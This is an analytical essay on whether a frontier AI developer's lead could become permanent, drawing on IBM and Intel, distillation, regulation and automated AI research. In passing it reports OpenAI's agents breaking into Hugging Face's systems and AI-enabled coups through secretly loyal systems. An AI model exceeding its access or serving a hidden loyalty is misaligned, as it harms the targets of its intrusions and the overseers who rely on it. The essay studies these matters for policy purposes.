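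The state-run newspaper Global Times reported that China's Commerce Ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened to retaliate if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Beijing had made a similar accusation against American firms in July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, found that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. But the Chinese companies had published those models for others to use, while American developers' terms forbid customers to build a competing model with the answers they get.

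Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, resembles Compaq's copying of the IBM PC's BIOS, because the imitator reproduces what a product does without seeing inside it. It can bring a follower close to the leader, but a model that learns only from a stronger one will struggle to overtake it. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's test when it came out, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The greater danger for a leader is losing the sales that pay for its next model. The leader can look for suspicious accounts, but competitors can learn from the same answers it sells to customers.

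### Google's old business and its new one

IBM lost control of the PC partly because its old and new businesses conflicted. Google had a similar problem with chatbots. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and by 2021 Google had a capable chatbot called LaMDA, which it did not release to the public. Soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that Google had to be more cautious than a start-up because mistakes could damage its reputation. In February 2023 an advertisement for Google's chatbot, Bard, contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

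Google's businesses had to share one reputation, as IBM's did. Google also had advertising revenue to protect, because a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for paid links. Stratechery wrote in 2025 that Google's search advertising was so close to a perfect business that it could only get worse.

OpenAI changed that calculation by launching first. Suppose a chatbot would earn Google 30 a year but cost it 40 in lost search advertising. Google would do better to wait. But if Google is going to lose the 40 to OpenAI's chatbot anyway, it gains 30 by launching its own. ChatGPT probably also reduced the risk to Google's reputation by teaching people to expect mistakes from chatbots.

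In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and in December it released the first Gemini model. Gemini had taken the lead by late 2025, and Google was still among the top few developers a year later. Its recovery drew on assets from the rest of the company, including its own AI chips, advertising profits and large collections of data. Stratechery argued that cloud computing was an especially good market for Gemini because Google had no advertising business to protect there.

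Google recovered by combining its AI teams, whereas IBM's PC business declined after IBM brought it back under central control. IBM's PC group needed little from the mainframe divisions beyond the company's name, so combining them mostly caused delays. Google's two laboratories needed the same chips, researchers and data. Bresnahan and colleagues concluded that only separation completely removes a conflict between businesses. Google still has such a conflict, but it has shown that an incumbent can recover anyway if its parts have enough resources to share.

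The conflict between Google's AI products and its search advertising could still return. In 2025 Google's AI summaries earned about as much from advertising as ordinary search results, according to Stratechery, but that may change as more people use AI to find information. IBM's PC sales also looked healthy for two years after the reorganization that weakened the business.

OpenAI now has a similar conflict. Evans noted that about 5% of ChatGPT's users pay, and that OpenAI had begun an advertising business partly to cover the cost of the others. A bank that buys AI services from OpenAI may worry that its supplier also runs a chatbot that earns money by influencing what people buy.

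### Meta and a failed generation of models

Meta's experience with Llama 4 is the closest parallel in AI to Intel's failure at 10 nm. Llama 3 had made Meta the leading developer of open-weight models. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed users, and critics accused Meta of making it look better than it was, because the version entered in a popular ranking was not the one people could download. Meta then delayed the largest model in the series. Like Intel, Meta had changed several things at once, including the model's basic structure, but it is not clear which change caused the trouble.

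Meta spent heavily trying to recover. In June 2025 it paid about $14 billion for a large stake in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, personally contacted hundreds of researchers and engineers and offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. Some refused, partly because Meta's repeated reorganizations had left them unsure who was in charge. In February 2026 Evans still counted Meta among the companies that had dropped off the frontier. Meta released a new family of models, Muse, that year, but they remained well behind the leaders.

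Meta's failure was less serious than Intel's because Meta could buy the same chips as its competitors and hire people who had trained better models, while Intel could not buy the experience that TSMC gained from making millions of chips for other companies. Meta also didn't depend on selling its models. Advertising revenue paid for its recovery, and people kept using the Meta AI assistant because it was built into apps they already had. Evans thought the assistant's usage figures looked good, even though people in the industry considered Llama 4 a fiasco.

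OpenAI and Anthropic have no such business to fall back on. They could copy Meta's methods, since a new training run takes months and a new chip process takes years, but they would have to pay for the next attempt while their existing model was losing sales. Anthropic kept most of its customers through a few months of weaker models in 2026, although its growth slowed. Nobody knows how long customers would stay with a developer whose models were a year behind.

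### Who keeps the profit?

IBM set the standard for personal computers, but Microsoft and Intel earned more from it because every clone needed their products. Nvidia is their closest counterpart today. It sells chips to nearly all the leading AI developers, so it profits whichever of them wins. Its chips are closer to being a bottleneck than any single AI model is, though Google and Amazon now design alternatives.

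Cloud companies are another possible winner. In 2025 Microsoft was entitled to part of OpenAI's future profits under a deal that ran until 2030, and OpenAI threatened to complain to the antitrust authorities unless Microsoft gave up that right. Microsoft was then the only other company that could sell access to OpenAI's models. By April 2026 Amazon was selling access too, which left OpenAI less dependent on one partner than IBM had been on Microsoft.

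Evans thinks AI models may become a commodity, a product so similar from every supplier that customers buy the cheapest. He says about half a dozen organizations have roughly equal models and overtake one another every few weeks, with no known way for one to build a lead that the others could never match. Network effects gave Windows a way to do that, but AI models lack them because people who use an app rarely know or care which model it runs on.

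Evans compared chatbots to web browsers. Both consist mainly of a box for typing and a space for results, so it is hard to make one much better than another, and the company with the best distribution tends to win. Microsoft won the early browser market through distribution, but other firms built the websites that made the money. ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users when Evans wrote, but 80% of its users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, an average of fewer than three a day.

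This argument is stronger for consumers than for businesses. Evans pointed out that Anthropic was almost unknown to the public, yet it had overtaken OpenAI in revenue within months by selling to companies. He also noted that even TSMC's near-monopoly on advanced chips gives it no control over the apps that run on them. TSMC still makes very large profits, however.

Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, agree that models are becoming a commodity but expect the leading developers to escape the effects by selling other things. They studied six industries that needed expensive infrastructure, including railways, electricity and airlines, and found that most of the companies that built it earned little and many went bankrupt. They estimate that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Recovering that in five years at a 5% profit margin would require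 $16 trillion to $32 trillion in yearly revenue. The larger figure is about a quarter of the world economy.

This calculation is too pessimistic. Net margin, the measure used for airlines, is what remains after a company deducts the yearly cost of its equipment, so an AI company with a 5% net margin has already recovered that year's share of its investment. But a margin that small would leave investors little reward for the risk.

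Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to move "up the stack", from selling access to a model towards selling finished products and services. IBM made a similar move from hardware to services. Narayanan and Kapur describe five ways a developer could keep its customers.

| Method | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Memory, documents and procedures build up around one developer's system | Other software companies hold much of the customer's data |
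| Ecosystem | Outside firms make additions for one developer's products | Attempts such as OpenAI's GPT Store have had little success |
| Contracts | Customers get better terms for committing to several years | Large buyers insist on being able to leave |
| Habits | Staff learn one tool and get worse at working without it | Researchers understand the effect poorly |
| Charging for results | The customer pays for each problem solved | Both sides can manipulate the count |

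They worry most about "digital workers", AI agents that join a company's teams. Anthropic launched an early example, Claude Tag, in June 2026. An agent that has learned how every department works could become an employee the company "cannot fire".

Axios reported that corporate technology departments were avoiding long commitments to one model so that they could switch. AI can also write much of the code needed to switch. That weakens lock-in that depends on programming, but an agent's knowledge of a company's work would still be hard to transfer. Lock-in to IBM's mainframes delayed customers' departure by years but did not prevent it.

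A developer that moves into applications also starts competing with its own customers. Cursor, a popular coding tool, uses models from several developers that sell their own coding tools. Intel struggled to win foundry customers for the same reason. Narayanan and Kapur cite researcher Nathan Lambert's prediction that developers will let sales of model access decline to protect more profitable products. That would leave part of the market to open-weight models, much as Intel left phones to Arm.

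If Narayanan and Kapur are right, a developer could become very profitable and still lose its dominance, as IBM did. Established firms such as Microsoft and Google may have an advantage, because they already sell software to the same companies and can include AI at no visible extra cost.

### Debts, lawsuits and voters

A developer with an excellent model can still run out of money. Anthropic's commitments, mostly for compute, average roughly $110 billion a year until the end of 2030, well above its revenue in late 2026. Evans reported that OpenAI claimed commitments for 30 gigawatts of computing capacity costing $1.4 trillion, compared with the 1.9 gigawatts it used at the end of 2025. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, privately questioned whether the company could pay for future contracts if revenue did not grow faster, according to Axios.

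Both companies rely on investors, who became more nervous in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, fell 5.5% on 5 November alone. OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing in September, but was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Raising $30 billion would mean selling about 2% of the company at that valuation and about 4% at half of it, so lower share prices would hurt OpenAI much less than investors refusing to buy at all.

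Developers also face legal action. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. That month, a group of nonprofits asked a court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, from developing more advanced models. IBM's experience suggests that such cases may matter most by making developers cautious, long before any verdict. But a court order against all five would leave foreign developers free to overtake them.

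Many voters oppose the expansion of data centres. Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres on 3 November 2026, by CNBC's count, and the industry lost nearly all of them. A ban on new construction makes existing data centres more valuable, so it could protect companies that already have enough capacity and hold back those still trying to grow.

These pressures have no close parallel at IBM or Intel because they affect most of the leading developers at once, but they can still change the developers' ranking. A general fall in investment would do the most harm to OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google and Meta could pay for AI from advertising revenue. Investors' response to Kimi K3 followed the same pattern, with the heaviest losses at companies that did little except develop models.

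### Rules for named firms and rules for capable models

Governments that want safe AI have to decide whom their rules should cover, and a list of firms is unreliable because the leading developers can change. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). The voluntary accord recommends that developers have internal controls that track dangerous abilities and block cyberattacks, a dedicated team to run the controls, an outside auditor to check them, and an independent board committee to oversee the work (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

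The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Its main advantage is speed, since six companies could agree to it without waiting for a law. Its weakness is that a new leader need not join. Moonshot, which released the world's third-ranked model two months before the signing, did not sign. A signatory that falls behind and runs short of money would also have a reason to cut its safety team, and would face no legal penalty for doing so.

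The European Union's AI Act sets a developer's duties according to its models, so a start-up that used enough computation to train a model would have the same duties as Google. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning that it could cause large-scale harm, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. A developer that offers such a model in Europe must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the developer is based elsewhere. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

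The weakness here is the threshold, because a follower can build a strong model with much less compute. Training takes roughly six calculations per token for each parameter in use. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is only a third of the European limit, and R1, which DeepSeek built from V3 with little further compute, was close to the frontier when it came out. The Commission can also classify a model as risky for other reasons, such as its abilities or number of users, but it has to notice the model first. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards after downloading it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use may fall outside the Act.

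Turnover also affects how carefully developers behave. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled companies that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Each gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger it creates. In an illustrative version with three companies, the period of rapid progress lasts 18 months. A common rule on how much each may put into research would extend it to 69 months. The contest for leadership accounts for 44% to 65% of the extra risk from racing, depending on how dangerous it is to move at full speed.

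These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest why a rule for a few named companies may not last. If the lead is easy to lose, a company that slows down for safety can expect a competitor to pass it. It has less reason to fear this when the same rule binds every competitor. The European Act comes closer to such a rule than the accord does, but it cannot stop a developer that stays out of the European market from taking the lead elsewhere.

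## Could automated AI research make a lead permanent?

IBM's engineers used computers in their work, but people did the research on new mainframes, and rivals could hire people too. AI models now write code, run experiments and analyse results at the companies that make them, so a developer's best model does some of the work on its successor. This is the strongest reason to doubt that AI will follow the pattern of earlier computer markets.

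Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI will help make better AI. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes the remark. Amodei was discussing the United States and China, but the reasoning applies equally to companies. It has four steps, each of which depends on an assumption.

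| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The firm with the best model uses it for research | The model does work that matters, and rivals have nothing as good |
| The firm's research speeds up | Extra research work brings progress even if compute grows no faster |
| Its lead grows | Rivals' research speeds up less |
| Rivals cannot catch up | They cannot copy the leader's models, hire its staff or buy enough compute |

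Writers on AI often call this process recursive self-improvement, but they use the term in several ways. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) prefers "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds staff or compute. The whole industry could accelerate like this without any one firm staying ahead.

### How much research AI already does

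METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models now reach up to 27 hours and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

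A computer can check the answers to most of these tasks, which also makes them easier to train on. Models did worse where success was a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Choosing a research direction is probably more like designing a test than fixing a program.

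OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they succeeded 46% of the time in October, compared with 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Staff chose which tasks to hand over, so the 46% isn't AI's share of OpenAI's research. But the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, so OpenAI evidently thought the help was valuable.

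Another measure, pretraining loss, shows how badly a model predicts unseen text before its developer trains it for particular uses. It is the logarithm of the model's perplexity, which is 2 for a model that gives every correct next token a probability of 50% and 1.25 for one that gives it 80%. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

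AI may not be the cause of a sudden improvement, because a firm that fixes an old problem and applies a backlog of ideas would show the same improvement. gw (2026) pointed out in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. Kaplan (2026) also noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems.

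METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came closest to measuring the effect of AI directly. Anthropic gave METR access to confidential information for the study. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

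If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose better software and more compute each used to provide half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. Software progress must then triple to double the total, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. Software research needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling its output with the same compute takes nine times the labour, because √9 = 3. Cotra put researchers' current speed-up at perhaps 10 times, after allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times.

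*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, includes a reply to METR's report that gives another, simpler explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. The reply points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that agents were too weak then to have caused it. Anthropic may have made the same change a year later. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again, the industry's best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not. This is a good objection, but METR had seen internal evidence that its critics had not.

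### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the feedback would have to be. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score. Progress sustains its own acceleration when

r × e × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%, and e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. The 6.5 comes from past models and measures how strongly the index responds to more efficient algorithms. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1 and e must exceed about 0.15. One point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, therefore has to make research more than about 15% more productive.

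They estimated the actual figure at about 9% a point. Anthropic engineers reported in early 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, and 9% compounded over 16 points is about a fourfold gain. The later report of a 12-fold speed-up does not show that the threshold has been passed, because it covers only labour. If labour is half of research effort, 12 times the labour raises total effort about 3.5 times, which is 8% a point even if Claude had gained no more than those 16 points.

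A two-year average can hide a recent increase, though. Cunningham and colleagues thought the benefit from each point was growing, and two of them had written in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What a four-month delay amounts to

Suppose that every firm's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and that a rival is four months behind the leader. The leader's horizon is then longer by a factor of

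2^(delay ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 2.2

If the leader's model can do tasks that take a person 27 hours, the rival's can do tasks that take about 12. If the doubling time falls to 1.8 months, the same delay means the leader's model can do tasks about 4.7 times as long as the rival's can, and the rival's is limited to tasks that take less than six hours.

| Rival's delay | Leader's advantage, doubling every 3.6 months | Leader's advantage, doubling every 1.8 months |
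|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 100 times |

If AI progress speeds up, a firm that stays the same number of months behind the leader can fall further behind in capability. A government that was unconcerned by a four-month lag between two firms in 2026 might be alarmed by the same lag in 2028.

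But feedback alone does not lengthen the delay. If the speed of research depends only on how good a firm's models already are, a rival four months behind passes through each stage as quickly as the leader did and stays four months behind. To extend its lead, the leader needs another advantage, such as more compute or knowledge that rivals cannot obtain.

Growth in the supply of chips helps the rival. Cunningham and colleagues cited an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, or about 50% every four months. A rival that is four months behind and has the same share of the world's chips as the leader therefore reaches each stage with about 50% more compute than the leader had, and should pass through it faster.

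### Compute as a limit

A laboratory with a million AI researchers still has to test their ideas, and tests of large models need a great deal of compute. How much this slows research depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily researchers can replace compute. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing and designing experiments better. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't speed up research unless the laboratory also runs more experiments.

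Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how much the firms increased compute per employee as wages rose relative to the price of compute. They did the calculation in two ways.

| What researchers need | Estimate of σ | Effect of 10 times the labour with the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in general | 2.58 | Research effort rises about 4.6 times |
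| Experiments close to the size of the best models | −0.10, in effect zero | Research effort does not rise |

The last column assumes that labour and compute initially mattered equally. The two estimates differ so much because the largest models grew very quickly. A unit of compute became much cheaper, but a test on a nearly full-size model became more expensive, so firms that seemed to be replacing people with compute may only have been paying for larger tests.

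The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always one third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in that ratio would matter little, but the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. The data also end before AI did much research.

METR's findings about Anthropic are newer evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argued that the extra labour could not have doubled the pace if compute were a strict limit, because compute had not begun to grow any faster. If AI did cause the acceleration, σ has not been close to zero so far. Davidson still thought compute might become a limit later, partly because some new methods may work only in larger models.

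AI may also run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues described what happens if AI speeds up only part of the work. If two processes each use half the compute needed to train a model and AI can improve only one of them, training will still need at least half the original compute, so efficiency can at most double. A leader that makes these improvements first progresses quickly and then slows down, which gives its rivals time to catch up.

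### Why rivals may keep up

Several firms are speeding up. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks in seven months, and Anthropic's models were improving at twice their old pace. The two firms' bursts of progress came at different times, and nostalgebraist noted that the lead passed from OpenAI to Anthropic as a result. This fits the frequent changes of leader in AI so far. A rival can also automate research without the best model, if one a few months older already does most of the same work.

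Knowledge also spreads between firms, because developers publish methods, researchers change employers, and followers can train on a released model's answers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Any firm could have used these improvements. The experiments were far smaller than a frontier training run, and leading firms also have private methods, but a follower can evidently make a lot of progress with public methods and data.

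Anthropic's redactions support this argument. The company told METR that it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers, so it must believe that rivals could use that information. OpenAI was more open and published its loss figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that this gave competitors a clearer idea of OpenAI's position.

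Leaders can make mistakes, too. Intel's learning curve was also self-reinforcing, yet it lost its lead because one manufacturing process failed. If gw is right, OpenAI had a similar failure and went two years without successfully scaling up its pretraining runs. Automated AI researchers might make such mistakes rarer or help the leader recover from them sooner.

### Withheld models and bought-up compute

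The leader can respond by keeping its best model to itself, because rivals can train only on answers from models they can access. OpenAI's loss figures included an internal model, and the Anthropic staff who reported a 12-fold speed-up were using internal models. If the leader's researchers start using each model six months before customers do, a rival that depends on copying is at least six months behind. The leader's horizon is then at least 3.2 times as long as the rival's at today's doubling time, and at least 10 times as long if the doubling time halves.

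A developer that withholds its best models risks losing the revenue it needs to buy compute. Anthropic could not pay for the compute it has already ordered if it stopped selling competitive models. While several firms are close together, customers can leave any developer that holds back too much. Competition discourages withholding less when one developer is far ahead, because that developer could sell a model just better than its rivals' and keep a much stronger one for research.

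Compute matters more as AI takes over research, because it then provides the labour as well as the computation for experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Their model includes a second feedback loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips and data. This loop can lengthen rivals' lag behind the leader, because a rival doesn't get the leader's revenue four months later.

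Buying up most of the world's AI chips would still be very difficult, because Google and Meta can spend their advertising revenue on their own supply. Nvidia also has good reason to want several large customers, since a single buyer could demand lower prices. A government could do more than a company to concentrate compute, for instance by restricting exports or giving one developer priority. Public opposition could also slow every developer. Cunningham and colleagues cited a report that local protests had led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

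### Concentration of power

Korinek and Vipra warned that if AI could do most human work, market concentration could become an unprecedented accumulation of power. A company that dominates word processors can overcharge for them, but a company with the only AI able to replace lawyers, programmers and managers could also compete with most of its customers and take much of the income that now goes to their employees.

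Researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, were more concerned about political power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) pointed out that anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who might refuse, and that AI could do these people's work. The danger is greatest if a few leaders have exclusive access to the strongest systems, or if someone secretly trains widely used systems to be loyal to them. A permanent lead would make exclusive access more likely, and the researchers recommended sharing capabilities among several institutions so that they could check one another.

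A company's technical lead does not automatically give it this kind of power. Governments control armies, courts and electricity supplies, and the US government acquired a tenth of Intel when the company needed its money and goodwill. Governments could also defend themselves with rival models. Models four months behind would be weaker, but there could be more of them. This defence works less well if progress is very fast. Cunningham and colleagues thought that even a small difference in technical skill could then create a large gap in power between firms or countries.

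A secure lead could also have benefits. In Gan's model, much of the extra risk from racing came from the contest for first place, so a firm that could not lose its lead might feel able to slow down and test its systems. A government would also have fewer firms to supervise. But the firm would have to choose to slow down, and nobody would be well placed to force it to. Forethought's argument and Gan's both depend on how a leader would behave without competition to restrain it. IBM and Intel provide little evidence about this, because both still faced rivals and regulators when they were strongest.

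AI developers have proposed slowing down together. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Pachocki had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. In November, Pachocki suggested that firms adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing Anthropic's loss figures.

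A common limit would also close gaps, since a rival four months behind would catch up if the leader waited at the limit for four months. A leader that expected its advantage to become permanent would therefore have the most to lose by agreeing to a limit, so agreement should be easier to reach while firms still expect the lead to change hands.

### Telling the two futures apart

| What to measure | If one firm's lead is becoming permanent | If the lead can still change hands |
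|---|---|---|
| Months between the first and second firm to reach the same ability | Rise with each generation of models | Stay level or fall |
| Pretraining loss at several firms | Falls faster at one firm only | Falls faster at several firms, perhaps in turn |
| Research gain from each extra ECI point | Exceeds 15% at one firm, which keeps its methods secret | Stays below 15%, or exceeds it at several firms |
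| Time between a firm's own use of a model and its release | Grows at the leading firm | Stays short because customers would leave |
| Share of new AI chips | Grows at the leading firm | Stays divided among several firms |

The most useful measure of a lead is its length in months, because gaps in test scores and time horizons can widen whether or not the lead is permanent. Measuring in months also avoids treating faster progress as proof of a permanent lead. Outsiders can estimate the lead from public models, but their estimate will be too low if the leader withholds its best work. A regulator would need to know when each firm's researchers began using a model and when customers could buy it.
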